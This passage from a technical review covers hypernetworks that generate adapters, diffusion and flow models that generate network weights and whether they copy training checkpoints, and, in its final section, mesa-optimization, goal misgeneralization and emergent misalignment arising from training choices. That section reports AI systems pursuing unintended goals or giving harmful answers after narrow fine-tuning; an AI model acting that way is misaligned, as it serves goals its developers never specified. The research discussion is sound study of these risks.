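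Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Skills*, found the same contrast on two benchmarks. With Qwen3-8B, their generated adapters beat prompting by 17.5 percentage points on ALFWorld. On SkillEval, a broader test of agents, the gains over prompting with three language models were 6.4, 2.2 and 0.04 points. For two of the three models, a generated adapter was little better than putting the skill in the prompt, though it freed up space in the prompt. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that safety instructions, which normally stay in the prompt throughout use, could be turned into adapters in the same way.

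### Scaling laws

In July 2026, Dhankhar and colleagues published the first systematic study of how hypernetworks for language models improve with size. They trained hypernetworks with 167 million to 2.8 billion weights, all starting from random values. Each one read a few facts from a knowledge graph, such as a person's place of birth, and generated a rank-4 adapter for a frozen Qwen2.5 model. Training used 1.25 million questions, some of which required combining up to four facts.

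The loss followed a power law

L = a · xᵇ

where x is the quantity being scaled and b is a negative exponent. For the width of the hypernetwork, b was −0.096, so doubling the width multiplied the loss by 2^−0.096, a fall of about 6%. Depth had a similar exponent, −0.088. But extra depth is very cheap, since the output layers contain nearly all the weights. Going from 1 to 16 layers cut the loss by about 22% and raised the computation per example by less than 2%.

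A larger target model helped more. Dhankhar and colleagues varied it from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and compared the hypernetwork with a fine-tuned LoRA adapter and with full fine-tuning, which they could only afford up to 7 billion. These are the exponents for the size of the target model:

| Method | Familiar subjects | Held-out subjects | Held-out subjects, reworded questions | Held-out subjects, multiple choice |
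|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernetwork | −0.226 | −0.184 | −0.107 | −0.171 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.250 | −0.151 | −0.083 | −0.119 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.249 | −0.183 | −0.069 | −0.101 |

On familiar subjects, doubling the target model's size cut the loss by about 14.5% with a hypernetwork and 16% with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. On multiple-choice questions about held-out subjects, the reductions were 11% for the hypernetwork, 8% for LoRA and 7% for full fine-tuning. Dhankhar and colleagues conclude that hypernetworks become more attractive for unfamiliar questions as models grow.

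The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Each exponent comes from only four or five model sizes, and the hypernetwork's lead over full fine-tuning on held-out subjects with the original wording (−0.184 against −0.183) is negligible. The hypernetwork also grew with the target model, from about 310 million to 2.8 billion weights, because larger matrices need larger output layers. Its exponent therefore reflects the size of both models.

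It is also unclear what the held-out tests measure. Before training, the language model knew the three held-out subjects (philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering) better than the others. Dhankhar and colleagues state that no test fact appeared in the training questions and that no method had access to the collection of facts at test time. If so, the scores mostly measure how well each method preserves and draws out what the model already knew, which is valuable but differs from storing new facts.

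### The geometry of generated adapters

In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (November 2026) showed that adapters generated by hypernetworks don't look like fine-tuned ones, which suggests that hypernetworks don't simply predict the result of fine-tuning. The team generated adapters for 500 SQuAD passages with Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, and fine-tuned other adapters on the same passages, either to predict the text or to answer questions about it.

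| Language model | Adapters | Average size | Average cosine between passages | Share of energy in the main direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Doc-to-LoRA | 30.2 | 0.144 | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fine-tuned on text | 5.6 | 0.005 | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fine-tuned on questions | 3.5 | 0.014 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | SHINE | 209.4 | 0.888 | 88.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | Fine-tuned on text | 8.5 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
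| Qwen3 8B | Fine-tuned on questions | 6.1 | 0.025 | 2.6% |

The cosine is 1 for two adapters that change the weights in the same direction and 0 for two that change them in unrelated directions. Fine-tuned adapters for different passages change the weights in almost unrelated directions. SHINE's adapters mostly make the same large change, with small differences between passages, and Doc-to-LoRA's lie in between. The last column gives the share of the adapters' total squared size that lies along a single direction. This share would be 0.2% for 500 equally large adapters in unrelated directions, which matches the value for the adapters fine-tuned on text for Qwen3.

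Experiments with CLIK suggest that the common part prepares the model to answer without a document, while a smaller, document-specific part holds the facts. CLIK adapts three matrices in each feed-forward block: the gate and up matrices, which take in the block's input, and the down matrix, which produces its output. Zhong and colleagues found that the changes to the gate and up matrices were nearly the same for every document. Using another document's gate and up changes lowered the F1 score on SQuAD from 46.3 to 40.5, while removing those changes lowered it to 13.2. Using another document's whole adapter lowered it to 7.2. When the researchers learned the common part once and generated only the remaining 7% of the numbers for each document, the average F1 fell from 30.0 to 26.4.

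The common direction matters when combining documents. Adding ten equally large adapters in unrelated directions gives a change about 3.2 times as large as one of them. With a cosine of 0.888, the sum is about 9.5 times as large. This probably explains why the model had an F1 score of 0.0 when Yang and colleagues added ten SHINE adapters together.

Their own method combines the documents before the hypernetwork produces any weights. It averages the documents' internal vectors, adds a learned correction and decodes the result into one normal-sized adapter. With SHINE, F1 fell from 56.8, when each question had its own document's adapter, to 50.2 for two merged documents and 30.2 for ten. With Doc-to-LoRA, it fell from 66.8 to 50.7 and 21.0. The merged adapters beat most of the alternatives, but a single small adapter still loses much of the information in ten short passages.

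### Replacing gradient descent or paying for it in advance

Hypernetworks replace gradient descent only when they are used. Doc-to-LoRA, for example, produces an adapter for a long document in about 0.2 seconds. This allows some uses that fine-tuning rules out. Augenstein and colleagues want to adapt a language model to the writing style of a phone's owner, but a phone can barely run the model, and training an adapter takes far more memory. Their hypernetwork generates the adapter on the phone using only forward passes, and they report quality equal to or better than prompting and fine-tuning.

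Hypernetworks shift the computation to an earlier training stage. Before deploying their hypernetwork to phones, Augenstein and colleagues have to train it by backpropagating through two language models, one that reads the user's text and one that uses the adapter. Training Doc-to-LoRA took about five days on eight H200 GPUs, or 960 GPU-hours. Ordinary distillation with 100 practice questions took 631 seconds per passage on one such GPU, so the hypernetwork saves GPU time only after about 5,500 passages, not counting the preparation of its training data. That is worthwhile for a service that handles millions of documents but not for a company with a few hundred. A new language model also needs a new hypernetwork, which has to process enough passages to make up for its own training.

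Gradient descent also limits what the adapters can do. It trained both the language model and the hypernetwork, using optimizers that people designed. Dhankhar and colleagues, for example, chose AdamW after it outperformed Muon in their trials. Doc-to-LoRA and CLIK train their adapters to imitate the language model with the document in its context, so the adapters can effectively do no better than that model. *LatentSkill* outperformed the same model with a prompt, but only after gradient descent had trained the hypernetwork on games played by a stronger model.

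Doc-to-LoRA beat distillation on SQuAD even when distillation had 100 practice questions and ten minutes. A hypernetwork trained on millions of passages can generalize across them, which gives it an advantage over a short training run that starts fresh for each passage. But the remaining error can be measured during a training run, and training can then continue, whereas a hypernetwork's single pass includes no check on whether the adapter works. Diffusion-based generators refine the weights they generate over many passes, but extra passes alone don't provide that check either. Charakorn and colleagues suggest starting with the hypernetwork's adapter and improving it with ordinary distillation, which would combine the two methods and reserve gradient descent for the documents where accuracy matters most.

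## Diffusion models that generate weights

Diffusion models that generate weights learn from networks that have already been trained, whereas hypernetworks learn from the performance of the networks they produce. Researchers train many networks by gradient descent, save their checkpoints, and fit a diffusion model to them, as others do with photographs. The diffusion model then turns random noise into new sets of weights.

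### From noise to weights

During training, a diffusion model mixes each checkpoint θ₀ with random noise ε, in proportions that depend on a step number n:

θₙ = √ᾱₙ · θ₀ + √(1 − ᾱₙ) · ε

The value of ᾱₙ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, when almost nothing of the checkpoint remains. A network with weights φ receives the mixture, the step number and often a condition c, such as a description of the task. It learns to estimate the noise by minimizing

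L(φ) = E ‖ε − ε_φ(θₙ, n, c)‖²

Suppose a checkpoint has a single weight of 3, ᾱₙ is 0.64 and the noise is −0.5. The mixture is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 2.1. Given 2.1, the network should output −0.5, and removing that noise recovers the 3. To generate new weights, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, often for a thousand steps. Even small errors in the weights can make a classifier inaccurate. When Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers partway through this process in *Text2Weight*, accuracy usually rose only after about 900 of the 1,000 steps.

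Flow matching, a newer alternative, uses a straight path. It draws a noise vector x₀ and a checkpoint x₁, picks a time t between 0 and 1, and trains a network to predict the velocity at the point between them:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, with velocity x₁ − x₀

If the noise is 1 and the weight is 3, the velocity is 2 along the whole path. Generation starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocities until t = 1. Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025), in *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, also consider paths that pass through checkpoints saved during training. If the training steps are very small, the ideal velocity along these paths is the negative gradient of the training loss, so the generator imitates the path of gradient descent as well as the final weights.

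The basic loss for diffusion or flow matching doesn't measure how well the generated weights perform the target network's task. When the training set is a finite collection of checkpoints, the noise predictor with the lowest possible loss generates exact copies of them. A diffusion model can produce new weights only by falling short of that optimum in a useful way, as image generators do.

### Permutation symmetry

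Weights are harder to model than images partly because the order of neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. If two neurons trade places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. In matrix form, for a permutation matrix P and an activation function σ,

W₂σ(W₁x) = W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x)

A layer with 64 hidden neurons has 64! orderings, or about 1.3 × 10⁸⁹, and each gives a different list of weights for the same function. With several hidden layers, the total is the product of each layer's number of orderings. There are other symmetries too. With the tanh activation, for example, flipping the sign of all weights into and out of a neuron doesn't change the function.

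A network with two hidden neurons shows why this causes trouble. Suppose it computes 3·relu(x) + 5·relu(−2x), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. Its incoming weights are (1, −2) and its outgoing weights are (3, 5). Swapping the neurons changes these to (−2, 1) and (5, 3). For an input of −1, both versions output 10. Averaging them gives incoming weights of (−0.5, −0.5) and outgoing weights of (4, 4), which output 4 for the same input. A generator that blends two good checkpoints can therefore produce a bad one, even when both compute the same function.

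Researchers have tried adding copies of each network with its neurons reordered to the training set, building permutation symmetry into the generator's architecture, and aligning the networks before training the generator. *DeepWeightFlow* (Gupta, Biggs and colleagues, 2026) uses alignment, for most architectures through Git Re-Basin, which reorders each network's neurons to match those of a reference network as closely as possible.

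### The main generators

In 2022, William Peebles and colleagues introduced G.pt, which takes a network's current weights and a desired loss and generates weights that should achieve that loss. They trained it on millions of checkpoints, each labelled with its test loss, from tens of thousands of training runs. A user can enter random weights, ask for a loss near zero and receive a trained network in one update. G.pt's digit classifiers had an average accuracy of 94.0%, compared with 94.4% for the final checkpoints in its training data. However, G.pt has 378 million parameters and works for only one small, fixed classifier architecture.

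HyperDiffusion (2023) generates 3D shapes by generating the weights of neural networks. Each network stores one shape, such as an airplane, by computing which points in space lie inside it. The diffusion model learns from the weights of 2,749 of these networks.

p-diff (2024) generates part of an image classifier. Its developers trained a classifier until it converged, continued for one more epoch, and saved 300 checkpoints at consecutive steps. An autoencoder compresses the weights, and a diffusion model generates new compressed versions. In the main experiment, p-diff generates only the last two normalization layers of a ResNet-18, or 2,048 of about 11 million weights. On CIFAR-10, its best network reached 94.36% accuracy, against 94.54% for the original.

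RPG (2025) generates whole networks by dividing their weights into chunks labelled with their positions. A recurrent network models how the chunks relate, and a diffusion model generates their values. Gupta and colleagues list the accuracy of its ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as 95.1%, compared with 95.3% for conventional training. Wang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Position*, report that RPG can generate ConvNeXt-L, an image classifier with about 200 million weights, in under 90 seconds. The generated network's accuracy on ImageNet is within a few tenths of a percentage point of a conventionally trained version's.

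These accuracies are impressive, but a program that copied a random checkpoint from the training set would score just as well.

### Testing for copies

*Generative Modeling of Weights* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether G.pt, HyperDiffusion, p-diff and Hyper-Representations copy their training checkpoints. Hyper-Representations, a method from 2022, compresses classifiers with an autoencoder and samples near the compressed versions of the best ones. The researchers measured the Euclidean distance from each generated network to the nearest training checkpoint. They compared this with the distance from each training checkpoint to the nearest other one, which shows how different a newly trained network would be. For G.pt, whose training included shuffled neurons, they checked every permutation of the training weights.

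| Generator | Average distance between a training checkpoint and its nearest neighbor | Average distance between a generated network and the nearest training checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | 50.0 | 8.11 |
| G.pt | 3.64 | 2.25 |
| HyperDiffusion | 109.5 | 7.03 |
| p-diff | 0.3 | 5.4 |

The result is clearest for HyperDiffusion, where 94.4% of generated networks were within a distance of 10 from a training checkpoint, while no two training checkpoints were within 50 of each other. The 3D shapes also matched, with visible differences only in details such as the edges of an airplane's wings. Networks from Hyper-Representations made the same prediction as their nearest training checkpoint on 98.5% of test images, while neighboring training checkpoints agreed with each other on 75.6%. The contrast was much weaker for G.pt (98.2% and 97.9%), because accurate digit classifiers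 agree on most images anyway.

A copy with small errors might still be useful if it behaved differently and remained accurate. To measure this, Zeng and colleagues compared the test examples that two classifiers got wrong, E₁ and E₂:

IoU = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

If one classifier is wrong on images 1 to 4 and another on images 3 to 5, both are wrong on two of the five images that at least one gets wrong, so the intersection over union (IoU) of their errors is 0.4. A generated network's score is its highest IoU with any training checkpoint, and a lower score means more novel behavior.

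The baseline added random noise to the training weights. Zeng and colleagues chose the amount of noise so that the noisy networks were about as novel as the generated ones, then compared accuracy. The noisy networks often matched or beat those from G.pt and Hyper-Representations. For HyperDiffusion, they compared distances between shapes instead of accuracy and found no significant difference. These three diffusion models and autoencoders therefore showed no clear advantage over adding noise, which needs no training.

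### Why p-diff looked better

p-diff beat the noise baseline, and its networks were even more accurate than its training checkpoints. They were also farther from the nearest checkpoint than the checkpoints were from each other. But all 300 checkpoints came from consecutive steps of one run, so each was almost identical to the next. A point in the middle of such a group can be farther from every checkpoint than neighboring checkpoints are from each other.

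The generated weights clustered around the average of the training weights, so Zeng and colleagues tried two further baselines. One averaged 16 randomly chosen checkpoints, and the other drew each weight from a normal distribution fitted to that weight's values across the training checkpoints. Both closely matched p-diff in accuracy and novelty.

Averaging also explains the gain in accuracy. Late in training, each batch pushes the weights slightly to one side or another of a good solution, and averaging cancels much of this noise. Averaging works here because the checkpoints come from the same run, so their neurons are in the same order. p-diff's training checkpoints were also close together, at an average distance of 6.9, compared with 46.1 between networks that Zeng and colleagues trained from different random starting points. p-diff thus reproduces a well-known benefit of averaging within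 a single solution and does not find a new solution.

### Attempts to prevent copying

Zeng and colleagues also tried remedies that reduce copying in image generators, including shorter training, different model sizes, dropout and added noise. None made the generated networks much more novel without making them worse. With fewer layers in G.pt, for example, the generated networks' distance from the nearest training checkpoint rose from 2.25 to 3.70, about the same as between training checkpoints, but their accuracy fell from 94.0% to 86.6%.

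Shuffled neurons did not help HyperDiffusion either. When one shuffled copy of each network was added to the training set, it no longer generated recognizable shapes, and with three, training failed to converge. The autoencoder in Hyper-Representations was trained on shuffled copies, but its reconstructions of a network and a shuffled version of that network had an error overlap of only 0.62. Since the original and shuffled networks compute the same function, a model that had learned the symmetry would score 1.

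A shortage of data doesn't fully explain the copying. An ordinary image diffusion model trained on 2,749 pictures of flowers, the same number of examples as HyperDiffusion had, generated new pictures. When trained on only 100 or 500 pictures, it often copied them. Collections of weights seem to vary in more independent ways than images do. By one estimate, images of handwritten digits vary along 7 to 12 dimensions, while the weights of classifiers trained on them vary along 56 to 86. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether this difference causes the copying.

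### DeepWeightFlow

Gupta and colleagues responded to this criticism by training on independent networks instead of checkpoints from one run. For each architecture, they trained 100 networks from different random starting points, aligned them in some versions, and fitted a flow-matching model. The generated networks performed about as well as the originals:

| Network and task | Weights | Training networks | Generated networks |
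|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier, MNIST | 26,506 | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 2.9 million | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | 94.5% | 93.6% |
| BERT, predicting review ratings (rank correlation) | 118 million | 0.790 | 0.791 |

The ResNet-18s worked only after Gupta and colleagues ran real images through them to recompute their normalization statistics. Without this step, their accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing.

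Independent training runs solve p-diff's particular problem, but the other three methods that Zeng and colleagues tested used separate runs and still produced near-copies. DeepWeightFlow seems to produce near-copies too. Gupta and colleagues measured the novelty of its networks and present the results as evidence of diversity. The generated ResNet-18s had an average maximum error overlap of 0.63 with the training networks. But their average distance to the nearest training network was only 0.36, while the training networks were about 28 from their own nearest neighbors. By the ratio of these two distances, DeepWeightFlow's networks are closer to copies than HyperDiffusion's.

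The distances from each training network to the nearest of the 100 generated ones support the same conclusion. They averaged 13.3, with a standard deviation of 14.0. If a copy lies about 0.4 away and an unrelated network about 28 away, these figures suggest that roughly half the training networks had a near-copy among the samples. The low error overlap is consistent with this, because an accurate classifier makes few mistakes, often on borderline images, so small changes in its weights can alter which images it gets wrong. On the digit classifiers, the generated networks had about the same accuracy and overlap as training networks with a little noise added.

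DeepWeightFlow handles large networks with principal component analysis, which also limits how novel the generated networks can be. This method describes each network by its position along the main directions in which the training networks differ. The training set for BERT has 100 networks, which can differ in at most 99 directions, so the flow model outputs 98 or 99 numbers, and a fixed calculation expands them into 118 million weights. Every BERT network it can generate is therefore a weighted combination of those 100.

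The generated networks are good starting points for other tasks. After five epochs of further training on STL-10, another image dataset, the generated ResNet-18s reached 84.63% accuracy. The networks used as training data reached 84.61%, so in this test, generating more had no real benefit for anyone who already had the originals.

### New widths and new tasks

There is stronger evidence that a generator produces new weights if it works for architectures with no checkpoints to copy. In *NNiT*, Kim, Mehta and colleagues (2026) generated controllers for a simulated robot arm, using networks with four hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. They trained a diffusion transformer on 64 combinations of widths and tested it on eight others. The transformer divides each weight matrix into small square patches, so it can handle a wider layer by using more patches.

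The 80 networks that NNiT generated for the unfamiliar combinations had average success rates of 78.8% at picking up a cube, 74.7% at pushing one and 54.9% at stacking. D2NWG, an earlier diffusion method that Kim and colleagues adapted for this test, reached 15.6%, 60.0% and 12.2%. NNiT's headline figures of 86% to 100% count only the ten best networks for each task.

Kim and colleagues measured how much the generated networks differed from one another, but not how close they were to the training networks. No training network had the same combination of widths as the generated ones, so NNiT could not have copied one whole, although it could have reused pieces. This is evidence of generalization, but it is limited by the source of the training networks. They came from 128 graph hypernetworks, which produce weights in a consistent order and can already handle different architectures. NNiT therefore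 learned to imitate the output of other weight generators, rather than networks trained in the ordinary way. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the neurons in the training networks without changing what any network computed, none of the 80 generated controllers could pick up the cube.

Tian and colleagues tested new tasks instead of new widths. Their method, Text2Weight, takes a written list of classes and generates the last two layers of a classifier, which contain 16,384 weights and sit on top of a frozen ResNet-18. On unseen tasks from three image datasets, the generated classifiers averaged 73.6% accuracy, compared with 64.0% for a single set of layers trained on all the classes in a dataset.

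The unseen tasks were new combinations of classes that Text2Weight had seen in training. In CIFAR-100, each of the 100 classes appeared in about 1,900 of the 9,600 training tasks. Accuracy was slightly lower on the training tasks, at 72.9%, which suggests that the unseen tasks were no harder. Tian and colleagues reported accuracy and the distance between the generated weights and conventionally trained weights for the same task, but in the main experiments they didn't compare Text2Weight with the obvious alternative of reusing the weights from the most similar training task.

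Generated weights can also be useful without being new. In a separate test on three small tasks, Tian and colleagues started ordinary training from them and reached an average accuracy of 83.5%, compared with 79.0% from the best standard random initialization.

### What a test of novelty needs

In a May 2026 position paper, Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should treat checkpoints as a standard type of data, like images or text, and sample new models from them instead of training each one. They accept the evidence of copying and acknowledge that most generated networks only match conventionally trained ones. They propose comparing every generator with simple alternatives, such as retrieving the nearest checkpoint or averaging several after alignment. These standards are sensible, but the paper reports no new experiments showing that existing generators meet them.

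*Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) develops such a test, comparing generated networks with independently trained ones on accuracy, error overlap and weight similarity together. Accuracy alone can't detect copies, and broken networks can score well if the only criterion is low similarity. Small changes to copied weights can also reduce error overlap, which is probably what happened with DeepWeightFlow.

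*A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) applies flow matching to the weights of pretrained language models, conditioned on their mixture of training data. Each generator learns from at most 85 mixtures, so copying is a serious risk, and one baseline returns the training example closest to the request. The study scores the generated values X against the true value y with

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X′ is a second, independent sample and lower scores are better. Suppose properly trained networks have a weight of +1 half the time and −1 otherwise. A generator that always outputs the average, 0, has a mean absolute error of 1. So does a generator that outputs +1 and −1 equally often, although it is correct. The second term separates them, giving the correct generator a score of 0.5 and the other a score of 1. A generator like p-diff, whose outputs cluster around an average, would lose the advantage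 that ordinary error measures give it.

### The largest generated networks

The largest whole generated network that Wang and colleagues cite is RPG's ConvNeXt-L, with about 200 million weights. They describe generating complete models at the scale of leading AI systems as an open problem. Some generated adapters are larger. HY-WU, a Tencent system, uses a generator with 8.1 billion parameters to produce adapters of 720 million weights for an 80-billion-parameter image-editing model.

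## Whose objective the trained model ends up with

People train a model to do well on a score they choose, but the model may learn to pursue something else that happened to score equally well during training. A learned trainer adds another objective, because researchers selected the trainer using a separate score.

### Objectives at three levels

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced most of the vocabulary for this problem. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, even though it keeps water in a bottle, because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

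Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through weight settings. The base objective is the score it uses to select a model, such as a loss or a reward. If the resulting model also searches, for example by comparing possible moves, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective of its search is the mesa-objective. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because a mesa-optimizer is one level below the process that trained it. The inner alignment problem is to make the mesa-objective match the base objective, and the outer alignment problem is to make the base objective match what people want.

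Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. Suppose a learned optimizer trains this agent. Researchers meta-trained the optimizer on many similar agents and kept the versions that raised average reward fastest, so the meta-objective is speed of learning. The base objective is the agent's reward, which is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. The agent learns to plan routes to red things, so its mesa-objective is to reach them. It earns full reward in the training mazes, so the optimizer also scores well. In a maze with blue doors and red boxes, the agent successfully plans a route to a box.

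This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in new surroundings but pursues the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a case in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Such tests show what an agent pursues but not whether it searches internally, and goal misgeneralization can occur without a mesa-optimizer.

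A learned optimizer isn't automatically a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues classify training an update rule as meta-optimization, because the rule is trained to optimize. Mesa-optimization occurs when training on some other task produces a model that searches because searching helps with that task. A rule like small_fc, the 197-number network described earlier, turns statistics into weight changes without comparing alternatives or representing an objective, and the search takes place in the training run as a whole.

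### An argument from unspecified biases

One argument for concern about learned trainers doesn't assume that they have goals:

1. Many weight settings fit the training data equally well.
2. The update rule affects which of these settings training reaches.
3. Meta-training selected the learned rule without regard to behavior off the training data.
4. Therefore, something that nobody specified helps to determine how the trained model behaves off the training data.

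A model with two weights illustrates the first two premises. It scores an object as w₁d + w₂r, where d is 1 for a door and r is 2 for anything red, and both are otherwise 0. The only training example is a red door with a target score of 1, so any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. Starting from zero, gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the inputs and reaches (0.2, 0.4). A simplified form of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient changes both weights equally and reaches (0.33, 0.33).

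| Update rule | Red door (training example) | Blue door | Red box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Sign of the gradient | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A learned rule could in principle reach any point on the line, including (1, 0), which ignores color, and (0, 0.5), which ignores doors.

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) notes that when a linear regression has many exact solutions, gradient descent converges to the one with the smallest Euclidean norm, and that changing the algorithm or even one of its settings can change the solution. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) proves that sign-based updates and Muon reach different solutions in a simplified setting. Sign-based updates tend to keep the largest weight small, while Muon tends to keep the largest singular value small.

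### Evidence from neural networks

Hand-designed optimizers also lead real networks to different solutions. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained classifiers on images of handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel whose position also indicated the digit. They tested the classifiers on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit. The classifier trained with SGD, which is gradient descent on small random batches, followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often.

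Dragutinović and colleagues explain their result using simple linear networks, where gradient descent learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest, while a simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed. This implies that neither optimizer is always better. When they made the pixel bright enough to become the stronger feature, Muon produced the classifier that was better at recognizing digits without the pixel.

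In another of their experiments, a network had to convert the numbers 1 to 4 from any of seven input codes into any of seven output channels. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. SGD and the simplified Muon both fitted these perfectly, but only the SGD network also got the other 35 right. The simplified Muon network had memorized each combination separately. The learned optimizer Celo2 orthogonalizes its updates as Muon does, so it may have the same tendency, although Dragutinović and colleagues didn't test it.

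In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how weights interact. They trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a digit-recognition task in turn, starting from identical weights and tuning each optimizer separately. The network trained with Shampoo forgot the earlier versions least, and its internal representations occupied fewer dimensions. When they trained a network on one pair of digits after another, Adam left it accurate only on the last pair, while Shampoo preserved some accuracy on earlier pairs.

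The evidence from language models is more mixed. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), models with 60 million parameters always reached a lower pretraining loss with Muon than with AdamW, but with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models did better after fine-tuning. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the two optimizers at nearly identical losses and found that Muon reached flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less, but flatness didn't predict the quality of the models' answers. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found that forgetting depended more on how far a model's outputs had moved from the original model's than on the optimizer.

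None of these three studies measured values or goals. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) came closer. It studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave a meaningfully better-aligned model at an equal or lower training loss. This counts against the idea that every change to the update rule will change a model's values. However, a schedule changes only the size of the updates over time, while a learned optimizer can also change their direction.

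The length of training seems to matter. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and it appeared late, after the models had mastered their training task. A faster optimizer could bring a model to that stage sooner if the number of steps stayed the same.

### Goals that persist from earlier training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how training history affects an agent's goals. They rewarded agents for reaching an object of a particular color and shape in a maze. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies on a second object, which gave 108 agents in total. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

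Brown and Young then placed two objects in each maze, sometimes with colors or shapes that the agents had never seen, and recorded which one the agent reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. To test whether an agent's choices were coherent, they gave every object a score and modelled the choice between A and B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice for 89.73% of the rest. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects, although training had never rewarded them for choosing between two goals.

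Agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second, even when the second goal didn't share them. When both goals shared a feature, such as being red, agents valued that feature more and learned to value the second goal's shape much less. Reversing the order of the goals could substantially change the agents' final preferences.

These results strongly support the first premise as it applies to goals, since agents that shared a final base objective ended up with different goals. They support the second premise only indirectly, because Brown and Young varied the sequence of tasks but kept the update rule the same, training every agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

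The experiment also shows that an unspecified goal can still be predictable. Brown and Young represented each agent by a few numbers and simulated how gradient ascent on the training reward would change them. The simulation accurately predicted the agents' preferences, even for types of training sequence not used to fit the method. Predicting the goals that result from a learned update rule might require a different simulation, because the rule doesn't have to follow the gradient.

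### What meta-training selects for

The third premise is too strong. It fits VeLO, whose meta-objective was the training loss, but some researchers instead use the loss on held-out data, which rewards some generalization.

*Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* examined the effect of this choice using a learned optimizer and a simple loss,

f(x, y) = ½(x − y)²

Every point with x = y has a loss of zero. From (3, 1), gradient descent goes to the nearest such point, (2, 2). The learned optimizer pushed the weights towards (0, 0), the solution with the smallest weights. People often add a penalty on large weights because it helps models generalize, but this loss had no such penalty. The optimizer had acquired its bias towards small weights during meta-training on held-out data. This supports the argument, because nobody specified the bias. But it also weakens the third premise, because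 the bias probably came from selecting for performance on new data.

However, held-back data usually resemble the training data. If the held-back mazes also have red doors, testing on them can't distinguish an optimizer whose agents seek doors from one whose agents seek red things. A more accurate third premise is that meta-training doesn't measure behavior on data unlike any it includes.

Researchers can address part of this problem. They could train agents in mazes with red doors but score the optimizer on how those agents do with blue ones, so that meta-training favors updates that teach agents to recognize doors. This would protect only against changes that someone had anticipated. They can also build a bias into the update rule. Pascanu and colleagues describe an update that multiplies each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's size. With a power of 1, a weight of 0.01 moves a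 hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights then tend to stay small, and people can remove many of them after training with little effect. *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2022) uses dynamical systems theory to design biases for learned optimizers. These biases made training more stable and helped the optimizers on unfamiliar tasks.

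### The same argument applied to Adam

An obvious objection is that all this also applies to Adam. Nobody selected Adam for how the models it trains behave on unfamiliar data, and the clearest evidence that the choice of optimizer affects the solution comes from hand-designed optimizers. Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP that when two possible models behave identically in training, the biases of the training process determine which one results, and this is true of every training process.

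The objection is correct, so the difference is only one of degree. Adam's formula is short enough for mathematicians to prove which solutions simplified versions of it favor, and people have years of experience with the models it produces. Each new round of meta-training creates a rule that lacks both the proofs and the experience. Meta-training also selects for whatever lowers the loss on its training tasks. If easy but misleading features work on most of those tasks, meta-training could favor a rule that picks them up quickly, though there is no direct evidence of this yet.

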